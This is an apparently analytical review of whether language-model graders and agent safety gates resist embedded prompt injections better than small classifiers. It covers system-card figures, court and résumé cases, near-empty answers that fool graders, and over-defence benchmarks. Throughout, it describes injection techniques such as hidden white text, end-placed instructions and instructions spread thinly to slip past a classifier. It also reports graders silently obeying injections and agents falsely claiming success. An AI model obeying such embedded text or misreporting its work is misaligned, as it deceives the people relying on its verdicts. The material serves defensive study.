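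A warning's position also seems to matter. Li, Filippov and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text as it writes. A warning placed before the student's answer reduced the attention on an injected instruction by 54.5%, while two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. The researchers suggest that an early warning lets the model treat the answer as data from the start. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences a model's output, and this analysis covers one model.

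Wording made a large difference in both studies that varied it. In the Wharton experiment, the long paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini. For Gemini-3-Flash, Li, Xiong and colleagues found that wording mattered more than anything else they changed, and their strongest wording controlled the outcome almost completely. Repeating the instruction up to nine times did not consistently increase its effect.

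The most dangerous place in a text for an injection varies by model. Injections at the end had little or no effect on Gemini 3 Pro, but the end was the most effective position against GPT-4o mini. It was also the most effective position against Gemini-3-Flash, a model closely related to Gemini 3 Pro, where injections at the end raised 91% of scores.

The length of the graded text has no simple effect either. Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable on long research papers than on student papers, possibly because thousands of words separated the injection from the grading instructions. But attacks also worked very well on short exam answers and ninth-grade essays. In a short answer, an injection can make up a large share of the text, and 32 invented examples can be much longer than the answer itself. An operator therefore can't estimate a grader's resistance from another study's average, and has to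 test it with the same model, prompt and kind of text.

### System cards test agents

Developers publish their own measurements of injection resistance in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. It also resisted 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI trained the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also based these evaluations on GPT-Red, so the figures may overstate resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

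An outside test produced higher attack success rates. Gray Swan, a security firm, selected 1,810 attacks from its public competitions and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. The estimate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reports on a Gray Swan benchmark as well. An extract in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% within 15 attempts, whereas OpenAI reported 27.0%. The two companies' tests evidently differed, so the figures do not show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as GPT-6 Astra.

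Developers have not made equal progress against prompt injection. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that 33% of injections succeeded on AgentDojo. Some of the progress comes from safeguards around a model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A grader that calls the model without those safeguards would not have that protection.

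All of these figures concern agents. Anthropic reports its injection tests for Opus 5 under agentic safety, and the Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card are attempts to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system, or move money. A model can recognise such an instruction partly because the action is harmful or unrelated to the user's request. An instruction to give ten out of ten may be harder to recognise, because the grader is allowed to give that score and many honest papers deserve it. But a grader usually has no tools and a fixed output format, so an attacker has fewer ways to misdirect it. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

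Resistance to prompt injection does not transfer reliably even between agent tasks. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Results for Google's models are another reason for caution about graders. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a Google DeepMind article about agents that read emails, documents and websites, describes Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family so far. Yet a plain hidden instruction raised about three quarters of the low review scores that Gemini-2.5-Flash gave.

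OpenAI's 99.99% figure for direct attempts is perhaps the most relevant to grading, but only if the operator puts the grading instructions in a system message and the graded text in a user message. Neither published set-up for *Humanity's Last Exam* does this. Anthropic's test of auto mode, in which no injection succeeded, is also relevant because the model returns a verdict on another agent's action. A similar test on essays or exam answers would be much stronger evidence for the defenders' case.

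### A casual cheat and a persistent opponent

Critics can object that the grading studies mostly used wording that the researchers had fixed in advance. The results therefore show what happens when someone pastes in a sentence without refining it, and provide little evidence about an opponent who keeps trying. Wanjura and colleagues make the same point about their own results. Li, Filippov and colleagues came closest to testing a persistent opponent by having a language model refine its instruction. The model worked against Gemini-3-Flash on other questions and saw only the change in average score. Its instructions were weaker and less consistent than the hand-written ones. The researchers think that the score alone gave the model too little information about why an attempt had failed.

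For many uses of graders, the casual cheat is the right opponent to test against. A student usually submits an exam answer once, never sees the grading prompt, and learns only the final score. The Wharton results are reassuring for a university that uses Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 to help grade essays.

An opponent with many attempts is a different matter, even for the model that did best in that experiment. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate was 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

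1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some targets resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. This helps operators whose prompts are among the resistant ones, but 63% is far too high for a gate that lets people try again. An attacker who searches for wording that works against a particular grader is a harder test.

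The defenders can reply that a small classifier would face the same opponent.

### Resisting without reporting

Frontier graders in the Wharton experiment usually ignored the injections but mentioned them in only 1.4% of trials. The rate was 4.1% for injections in the middle of a paper and 0.1% for injections at the beginning or end. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, mentioned them in 0.1% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did.

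Graders may have failed to mention the injections only because the task asked for scores and nobody had requested a report. The long paragraph also told graders not to mention it, and they mentioned it less often than they mentioned the single sentence (0.6% against 2.3%). Some graders may have refused to give full marks but still followed the instruction to stay silent.

A grader that doesn't report an injection creates problems for the operator even when its score is right. A teacher doesn't learn that a student tried to cheat, and someone probing a safety gate can keep experimenting without raising an alarm. The operator also can't tell from a correct score whether the grader recognised the injection or whether that particular wording just happened to fail. Wanjura and colleagues recommend that a language model review the transcripts when the stakes are high. The reviewer would also need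 the graded papers, since the graders' replies rarely contain signs of an attack.

Successful attacks can be easier to spot when the grader explains its verdicts. Li, Filippov and colleagues found that when an attack succeeded, the explanation often referred to the injected instructions the grader had followed. An operator who keeps the explanations can search them for these references, but only after the grader has produced the wrong score.

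The same team screened the answers before grading with PIGuard, one of the small classifiers in Liu's comparison. It caught 94% of answers with hand-written instructions, 88% of those with refined instructions and 78% of those with invented examples, and at least 98% of its flags were correct. For most graders, PIGuard reduced successful attacks far more than the warning did, assuming that the operator could restore the original score of every flagged answer. OSS-Guard, another guard model, caught 96% of the answers with hand-written instructions but only 7% of those with refined instructions and 3% of those with invented examples. PIGuard did far worse on AgentDojo in Liu's test, so its success here may not carry over to other kinds of text.

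## The case for asking who wrote the text and what the verdict decides

Unlike the first two positions, the third holds that no general fact about language models or small classifiers can settle which one a particular system should use. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, held up well against a student's single submission but not against an attacker with a hundred attempts.

On this view, the risk from embedded instructions depends on the writer's motive, how many attempts the writer gets, what the writer learns from each verdict, and how much harm a false pass would do. An operator can often assess these factors before choosing a grader or classifier.

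Some lawyers reason similarly about hidden text in documents. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, points out that most documents disclosed in a lawsuit predate the dispute, so their authors had no reason to address a reviewer's software. He sees the real risk in documents that people write once they expect litigation. A Mondaq article by the law firm Jones Walker compares three incidents that used the same hiding technique but differed in whether anything inspected the document before a model read it, and in what the model could do with its output. The firm advises ranking AI tools by what they can execute rather than by what they can read.

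### Outside attackers

One of those incidents shows how an outsider could steal a user's login details. In December 2025 researchers at PromptArmor, a security firm, tested Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers. They hid text in a document, disguised as a quotation from a witness. When a user asked Vincent for the document's quotations, it output the researchers' web address, and a counterfeit login page appeared over the chat. Anything the user typed there would have gone to an attacker. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

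An outside attacker has a strong motive and often can't be punished. The attacker can usually try many times, and can tell whether each attempt worked by whether the password arrives or the command runs. Anyone who can buy the product can also practice on a private account, where failures have no consequences.

The damage in Vincent's case came from an interface that displayed whatever the model produced as working web content. A grader that can return only "yes" or "no" could not have shown a login page. But if a "yes" releases an agent's command, that answer is all an attacker needs. The first position's argument is therefore strongest for a gate that strangers can query.

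### People with a stake in the score

Students, job applicants, researchers and litigants also gain from a favourable verdict. They usually submit once, under their own names, without knowing which model will read the text. Some academics hid prompts in their papers in 2025 to influence peer review, but a few incidents are weak evidence of how common such attempts are.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, counted prompt injections in 196,682 resumes from 2019 to 2025, supplied by hireEZ, a recruitment-software company. Their detector first applied fixed rules to find text that human readers could not see, such as white letters on a white page or type smaller than four points. GPT-5 then classified each hidden passage as attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 resumes, about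 1% of the total. Manual checks suggested that 86% of the flags were correct.

Only 9.5% of the flagged resumes in one collection and 4.3% in the other contained an instruction. That is about 140 resumes, or one in 1,400 overall. The other flagged resumes contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience, or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some applicants were already doing this in 2019, before employers commonly used language models, presumably to get past keyword searches.

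This weakens the case for small classifiers in hiring, because hidden keywords can work on a model that doesn't follow instructions. A classifier trained to recognise qualified applicants could be just as easy to mislead. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* obscures the difference between hidden keywords and hidden instructions. It reports that at least 1% of the resumes contained hidden instructions, but the study's own breakdown implies less than a tenth of that share.

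In the collection that covers the whole period, the share of flagged resumes stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. This is less dramatic than the accelerating trend the university also describes, or the noticeable increase over the past one to two years that the paper's abstract mentions. The number of manipulated resumes may still be growing, because the number of applications is. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have started looking for hidden text. If so, the operator's list of questions should also include how likely a penalty is.

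The team found no searched attacks. The team assumes that applicants can't query an employer's system, which would explain why nobody had tuned an attack against such a system. But searched attacks often look like meaningless strings, and GPT-5 may have classified some of them as leftover formatting. The rules would also have missed any instruction in ordinary visible text.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text helped anyone get an interview. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) used controlled experiments to test how injections affect rankings. An injection reliably improved an applicant's position when the candidates were similar and few of them used one. The advantage shrank as more candidates used injections and collapsed when most did. When the candidates differed in quality, injections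 helped less on average but sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

### Litigants

Court cases give better evidence of motive, because judges have asked the authors to explain themselves. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers about R$84,000 (US$16,000), which was 10% of the sum in dispute. Their petition, which claimed overtime and other payments for a farm machine operator, contained instructions in white text for any AI system to contest it only superficially and not to challenge its documents.

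Accounts of the discovery differ. According to the judgment, as reported in TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, Galileu, the labour courts' AI assistant, raised an alert and blocked the passage. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of a state bar association, writes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that the court found the text by examining the file itself. Sagin also doubts that Brazilian courts generally filter such text automatically. Both accounts may be right about this case, since Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that Galileu detected the white text and the court then changed its colour to read it.

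Tavares (2026) reports in *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* that the lawyers said they had hidden the text to protect their client from AI. The judge thought they had wanted to make the employer's AI write a weak defence, or the court's AI write a compromised draft judgment. The employer never filed a defence for the text to weaken. The judge found no concrete harm but fined the lawyers for the attempt.

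In Connecticut, Matthew Elliott was representing himself in a lawsuit against a medical company, New York Bariatric Group. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion containing instructions in tiny white text for any AI model to agree with him and help reverse an earlier ruling. Judge Walter Spader ordered him to explain. Elliott then hid more messages in later filings, including a greeting and a link to a *Nosferatu* video, according to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*. On 6 August Spader sanctioned the attempt by taking away Elliott's right to file electronically, although the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings. He noted that the text was aimed at "whatever tool any reader might use".

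Elliott called his hidden text an "audit" of the court. According to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, he argued that nobody would discover the instruction if no AI read the filing, and that if one did, its response would reveal that the court was using AI. The judge did not accept this as an excuse, but Elliott was right that a response can be informative, since an injection's author may learn from it what kind of reader evaluated the text even if the verdict doesn't change.

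Bonin (2026) reports in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* that by November 2026 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. In the first case at the country's Supreme Court, the lawyer admitted the tactic and said that "anguish" had driven him to it, according to Macia (2026) in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*. Cristiano Zanin, one of the two justices who had voted to fine him, said that he did not use AI for his votes.

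So people who could lose licences and lawsuits will try injections, sometimes in courts where no model is reading. The known attempts were crude, but courts are more likely to catch crude attempts than subtle ones. The cases show that a motive exists, but we can learn little from them about how often a more careful author succeeds.

### Models as authors

Unlike a human author, a model that writes benchmark answers has no career at stake, and it can mislead a grader without intending to. It usually gets one attempt at each question and no feedback from the grader. A model in training can make a huge number of attempts, and each verdict changes what it writes next, so it may come to exploit a grader's weakness without anyone planning an attack.

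### Innocent authors

Most authors have no interest in manipulating the reader, but their texts can still be full of instructions. A company might ask a grader to rate its saved prompts for clarity, and every one of them would be an instruction to a language model. Nearly every sentence in a recipe is an instruction. A security newsletter may quote an attack word for word to warn people about it.

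A language model can mistakenly carry out the instruction here instead of assessing it. GPT-4o did something similar without an attacker when it disputed a school problem instead of marking the answer.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small experiment with a harmless instruction. Howard's team prepared two algebra quizzes that looked identical in print, each with five questions and an optional challenge. One file also contained invisible text, including a sixth problem, a request that the AI identify itself, and a request involving a cryptographic signature. The team gave each file to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

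Both assistants ignored the requests about identity and signatures but solved the sixth problem. Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness even though the problem was not on the printed page. Codex solved it despite first writing that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content rather than instructions.

Each assistant processed each file only once. The task was also to solve a quiz, so another algebra problem fitted it much better than it would fit a grader's task. Still, the result suggests that a model can reject a suspicious request and accept an ordinary one from the same hidden text. The requests in an innocent document are mostly ordinary.

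A small classifier can't make this mistake because it can't solve a problem or follow a recipe. But it can make the opposite mistake of treating a harmless instruction as an attack, as Willison feared would happen to his posts.

The resume study shows that a detector can flag most innocent authors. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which contained hidden text that the team had confirmed by hand. DataSentinel, a language model fine-tuned to detect injections, caught 87 of the 100, but only 0.9% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 90% of the harmless resumes. PromptGuard, a trained classifier, raised very few false alarms but caught only 5 of the 100. PromptArmor, which prompts a language model to look for injections, caught 7. PromptGuard and PromptArmor look for explicit instructions, which most of the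 hidden text did not contain.

Hidden text is not proof of bad intent either. False alarms from the team's own detector included watermark fragments and decorative text in the same colour as the background. One of the Brazilian lawyers Tavares mentions called the hidden text in his filing an accidental "technical residue". That excuse is hard to check, but the resume study found enough genuine accidents that an operator can't dismiss it automatically.

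Innocent instructions do not push a grader's mistakes in a consistent direction. A recipe contains no request for ten out of ten, so a grader that it distracts may return a score that is too high or too low, or an answer in the wrong format. The wrong format would at least alert the operator, but software that forces the reply into fixed fields, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*, can hide the problem, because the grader has to return a verdict even when the recipe has distracted it.

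### What a wrong verdict costs

The table compares a gate with two common uses of graders. Individual systems will differ.

| | Gate on an agent's actions | Benchmark grader | Grader of exams or job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Often none once the action has run | High, if the operator keeps the answers | Partial, through appeals |
| Averaging over many items | None, as each verdict takes effect alone | Over hundreds or thousands of answers | Little help to the person affected |
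| Feedback to the author | Pass or refusal, at once | Usually none for each answer | A mark or a rejection, often much later |
| Human review | Too slow for most actions | Practical for a sample | Practical for disputed or borderline cases |
| Cost of a false pass | As high as the worst action it allows | A fraction of a point | An undeserved grade or interview |
| Cost of a false alarm | An interrupted task | A fraction of a point | An unfair mark or rejection |

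Human review helps less than the table may suggest if the reviewer sees only the verdict. Sagin explains that Brazilian rules require a judge to review whatever a court's AI system produces. But a judge can't tell from a plausible draft whether the system followed the court's instructions or a litigant's. Jones Walker therefore recommends checking incoming documents before a model reads them.

The effect of a false pass depends on the setting. Suppose a grader or safety gate wrongly accepts one in every thousand bad texts. On a benchmark of 2,500 questions, at most two or three wrong answers would be marked correct, raising the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. This would make no practical difference, because the sampling error for a model that gets about half the questions right is one percentage point.

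Now suppose that the same device guards an agent, and an attacker makes 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The true figure would probably be lower, as it was for Opus 4.5. But a rate that is excellent for a benchmark can still be poor for a gate, because the attacker may need to get through only once, even if the other 999 attempts are refused.

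False alarms add up in a gate as well. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of tasks that take 50 actions. An operator who makes the gate much stricter to guard against attacks may end up with an agent that nobody can use.

### Averages and rankings

Averaging protects a benchmark only against errors that affect all models alike. Let p be the true share of a model's answers that are right, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the measured score is

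s = p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f)p.

If f is the same for every model, all the scores rise and the gaps between them shrink, but a model with a higher p still gets a higher s.

The ranking can change when f differs between models. Suppose model A answers 40% of the questions correctly and model B answers 43%. If the grader accepts a tenth of A's wrong answers and none of B's, A's score rises to 46% and it overtakes B. Adding more questions would only reduce the random error, which would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

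Similarly, Baxi and colleagues found that an injection helps an applicant move up when few others use one, but stops helping when everyone does. The comparable risk for a benchmark is that one model's answers contain more text that sways the grader than another model's do.

Even without an attack, a model that often quotes prompts in its answers could distract a grader more often than a model that doesn't. A grader may also give its own writing higher scores, as GPT-4.1 seemed to do with essays. A benchmark operator therefore needs to know the grader's false-pass rate for each model, since a low overall average can hide a large difference between models.

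### When the author is unknown

Supporters of small classifiers can object that an operator often doesn't know who wrote the text. Smith notes that a solicitor might pass on a client's document without realising that it contains hidden instructions. Even an investigation may not establish who wrote the text. The Brazilian bar suspended both lawyers in the Parauapebas case, then lifted one suspension because a technical check had not confirmed that that lawyer had touched the electronic file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*.

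A single text can also have several authors. A web page may include comments from strangers, and an agent's report may quote an email from an attacker. The cautious response is to plan for the least trustworthy person who could have added text. For anything from the open internet, that person is an outside attacker, so the third position requires the system to have as much resistance as the first does.

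An operator also has to ask both questions again whenever a grader's use changes, because the answers can go out of date. Developers can take a grader they built for a benchmark and use its verdicts as a training reward or a gate, which changes both who writes the text and how much harm a false pass does. Jones Walker makes a similar point about the Connecticut courts, which are protected only until they start using AI to read filings.

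This position still leaves many uses for capable graders, where they need to handle only casual cheats or innocent documents. For a gate that strangers can query all day, an operator who knows who wrote the text and how much harm a wrong verdict would do can judge how much resistance the gate needs, but not whether a small classifier or a language model would provide more of it.

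## Whether a classifier that takes no instructions is harder to fool

A small classifier is a function s that turns a text x into a score. The gate flags x when

s(x) ≥ t,

where t is the operator's threshold. A grader draws its verdict v from a probability distribution,

P(v | I, x),

where I is the operator's instruction. The text x can change the score but not s, whereas a grader may treat part of x as if it belonged to I.

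Once the operator has fixed the instructions I, the grader's probability of returning "pass" depends only on the text x, as a classifier's score does. In both cases, the attacker is looking for a bad text that the system will accept. Instruction-following makes the search easier against a grader, because the attacker can ask for a pass in plain English but can't ask a classifier for a low score.

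### Three sources of error

A wrong verdict can come about in three ways:

1. The grader obeys x instead of I.
2. Either device misjudges x because of features unrelated to its quality or harmfulness, such as its length or a particular word.
3. The device reaches the right verdict, but the program that reads its output extracts the wrong one.

A grader can be fooled into obeying an instruction in the answer or into misjudging the answer's quality, and only the first requires a model that follows instructions. A padded list, for example, can raise a score without asking for anything. Reversing the request can help to separate obedience from misjudgement, because an obedient grader should mark an answer down if the answer asks for a low score.

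A small classifier outputs numbers, so parser errors hardly affect it. They matter more when software has to find an answer in free text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, reports that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by up to 10 points.

Suppose that every false pass has exactly one of these causes. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the shares of bad texts that a grader passes through obedience, misjudgement and parser errors, and let c₂ be the share that a small classifier passes through misjudgement. If the classifier has no parser errors, it lets less through than the grader only when

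c₂ < g₁ + g₂ + g₃.

Injected instructions can't take over a small classifier the way they can a language-model grader, because the classifier doesn't follow instructions. But it could be much easier to fool in other ways, since it captures less of a text's meaning.

### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed that a model in training had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock opening phrases, which its grader kept accepting. They then tested ten near-empty answers. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were phrases, in four languages, that introduce a solution without giving one. None of the ten told the grader to do anything.

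Twelve graders judged each of the ten answers as a reply to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. They saw the question and the correct reference answer. The prompt for the general-purpose models told them to return "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every "YES" was a false pass. The table gives each grader's average false-pass rate over all ten answers and five benchmarks, and its rate for the worst combination of answer and benchmark.

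| Grader | Average false passes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (trained to grade) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (trained to grade) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (trained to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
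| Master-RM-32B (the team's own) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM-7B (the team's own) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current graders, but they show that a grader can accept worthless text without obeying it. Parser errors are an unlikely explanation, because the software could read at least 99.8% of each tested grader's verdicts in a separate check on ordinary answers.

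Error rates also vary widely by subject, which the averages don't show. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted under 1% of near-empty answers on a benchmark of mixed subjects but 28% on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. o1 was fooled more often on easy problems, accepting 17.6% of these answers on GSM8K, which is grade-school arithmetic, and 0.4% on AIME.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted answer. They had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reference and the submitted answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false-pass rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions, so the explanation is incomplete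 at best.

If the suspicion is right, these graders did not follow the operator's instruction or anyone else's. A small classifier would not try to solve the question, but it may pass an empty answer for other reasons.

Two obvious remedies were unreliable. Having the grader reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-pass rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Using a larger model did not consistently help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-pass rate was lowest for the smallest model, which barely agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers. The rate rose for the next sizes up, fell at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

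Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded answers that an earlier project had used to train Multi-sub RM. They chose 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restated the task. They labelled these sentences "NO", checked that none matched the ten test answers, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to produce the Master-RMs at the bottom of the table. On 500 ordinary answers, the smaller model's agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.90, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

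Much of this improvement seems to come from ordinary training on graded answers. Multi-sub RM has the same base model as Master-RM-7B and lacks only the 20,000 fragments. It already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts also differed, which may explain part of that gap.

The remedy held up fairly well on unfamiliar inputs. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tested Master-RM-7B on two other sets of short inputs, and the model passed 1% of one set on average and between 1.7% and 6.7% of the other, depending on the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of graders that write out a judgement and discriminative verifiers, which classify an answer directly. Simple patterns fooled the graders in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not developers had fine-tuned them, while the verifiers remained robust.

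Similar attacks were already known. Zhao and colleagues recount that Raina, Liusie and Gales found in 2024 that adding simple, all-purpose phrases to poor answers made graders much more likely to prefer those answers. The same year, Shi and colleagues published JudgeDeceiver, a prompt injection that, according to Al Masoud and colleagues, made graders select the attacker's answer.

### Misjudgements without an attacker

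Graders can also misjudge work that nobody designed to deceive them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that graders put completeness, politeness and formatting ahead of correctness. They make similar errors when they assess software agents.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether graders detect when an agent has claimed success without doing its task. One measure was how well they distinguished these false successes from runs in which the agent failed and admitted it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All 25 combinations of grader and prompt scored between 0.18 and 0.30, because the graders rated the false successes as more successful than the admitted failures. They treated a long series of actions as a sign that the agent had finished, even if the actions had changed nothing. In a related test, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification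 did not help.

A more capable grader may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a small study of programming tasks, a frontier model praised code that mishandled touching intervals. The model solved the same task in one of three attempts, and its answers contained versions of the same misconception. A cheaper model solved the task in all three attempts and was not fooled by the buggy code. With so few attempts this is only an illustration, but it shows why g₂ need not shrink as models get larger.

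### Long texts and unfamiliar wording

One weakness of small classifiers is that they can read only a little text at a time. Many encoders accept 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. In their review of earlier work, Neves and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues (2026) spread a malicious instruction through a long text. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a Meta classifier with 86 million parameters, missed it every time. Each portion the classifier could inspect contained too little of the instruction to look suspicious, but the language model behind the gate read the whole text and could reassemble the instruction.

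An operator can cut a long text into pieces and block it if any piece scores above the threshold. This covers the whole text but gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. A document of 10,000 tokens needs 20 pieces. If each harmless piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the gate will block about 18% of harmless documents. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also make it easier to get an instruction past the gate by spreading it thinly across the text.

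Unfamiliar wording is a problem because a classifier learns s from examples, and there is little reason to trust its scores on texts that look nothing like them. PIGuard's collapse on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison is an extreme case. Other systems decline less steeply, such as one mentioned by Neves and colleagues whose F1 fell from 0.98 to 0.90 between datasets. They also cite a 2026 study by Fomin, *When Benchmarks Lie*, which tested detectors on a whole dataset held out of training. It found that the usual split, which puts texts from the same datasets in both training and test, overstated by up to 8.4 points how well detectors rank attacks above harmless text.

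Small size is not always the cause. In another study in the same review, networks with only 22,000 to 24,000 parameters handled look-alike letters and odd spacing best. They process individual characters, so strange spellings disrupt them less than models that process word pieces. This should help against disguised words, but not much against a type of harmful request that uses ordinary words and was missing from the training data.

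### False alarms on text about injection

A classifier that looks for injections uses embedded instructions as evidence of an attack. The crudest attack on a grader, an open command to ignore its instructions, is therefore one of the easiest for such a classifier to catch. However, the classifier also raises false alarms on harmless text that contains the same words, a problem that Willison foresaw and researchers call over-defence.

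In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test for it called NotInject. They looked for words much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences that each contained one, two or three of these words, and the researchers checked the sentences by hand.

Three open classifiers, from Fmops, Deepset and Meta, flagged between 94% and 99% of the sentences. Li and Liu attribute this to the trigger words, but the same classifiers flagged 65% to 73% of ordinary harmless text, so they were far too sensitive in general. ProtectAI v2 shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, because it flagged 14% of ordinary harmless text and 43% of NotInject. When Li and Liu gave it a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, its attention concentrated on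 the word "ignore", and it classified the question as an injection.

Language models also made this mistake. GPT-4o flagged 13% of NotInject when prompted to look for injections, and Llama-2 flagged 24%. LlamaGuard 3 flagged only 0.3%, but it caught just 28% of the attacks in the study.

Li and Liu's remedy resembles the one for near-empty answers. They first trained a classifier normally, then fed it each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, added them to the training data, and trained the classifier again from scratch. Its false-alarm rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 76% to 77%. A standard method for reducing reliance on such shortcuts had nearly the same false-alarm rate but caught only 66%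 of attacks.

Newer guard models do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the NotInject sentences. Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rate rose from zero with one trigger word to 3.5% with three, and Granite's rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Most of these guards are language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful content in general, so some of them may pass the test because they are not very sensitive to injections. An operator would need to check their detection rates on injections before preferring them to a small classifier.

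NotInject's sentences are short and stand alone, but in real use trigger words often appear in the middle of a document or a tool's output. *CAPTURE* (2025) therefore places harmless instructions with trigger words inside the kind of text that a particular application handles. It also trains separate classifiers for Python, films and stocks, which may improve accuracy but is less convenient than using one small gate for everything.

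### How the two compare in direct tests

Some comparisons favour checkers that take no instructions. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language-model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. But on general science questions, where a correct answer can take many forms, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers, which made them unusable as graders there even though they followed no embedded instructions.

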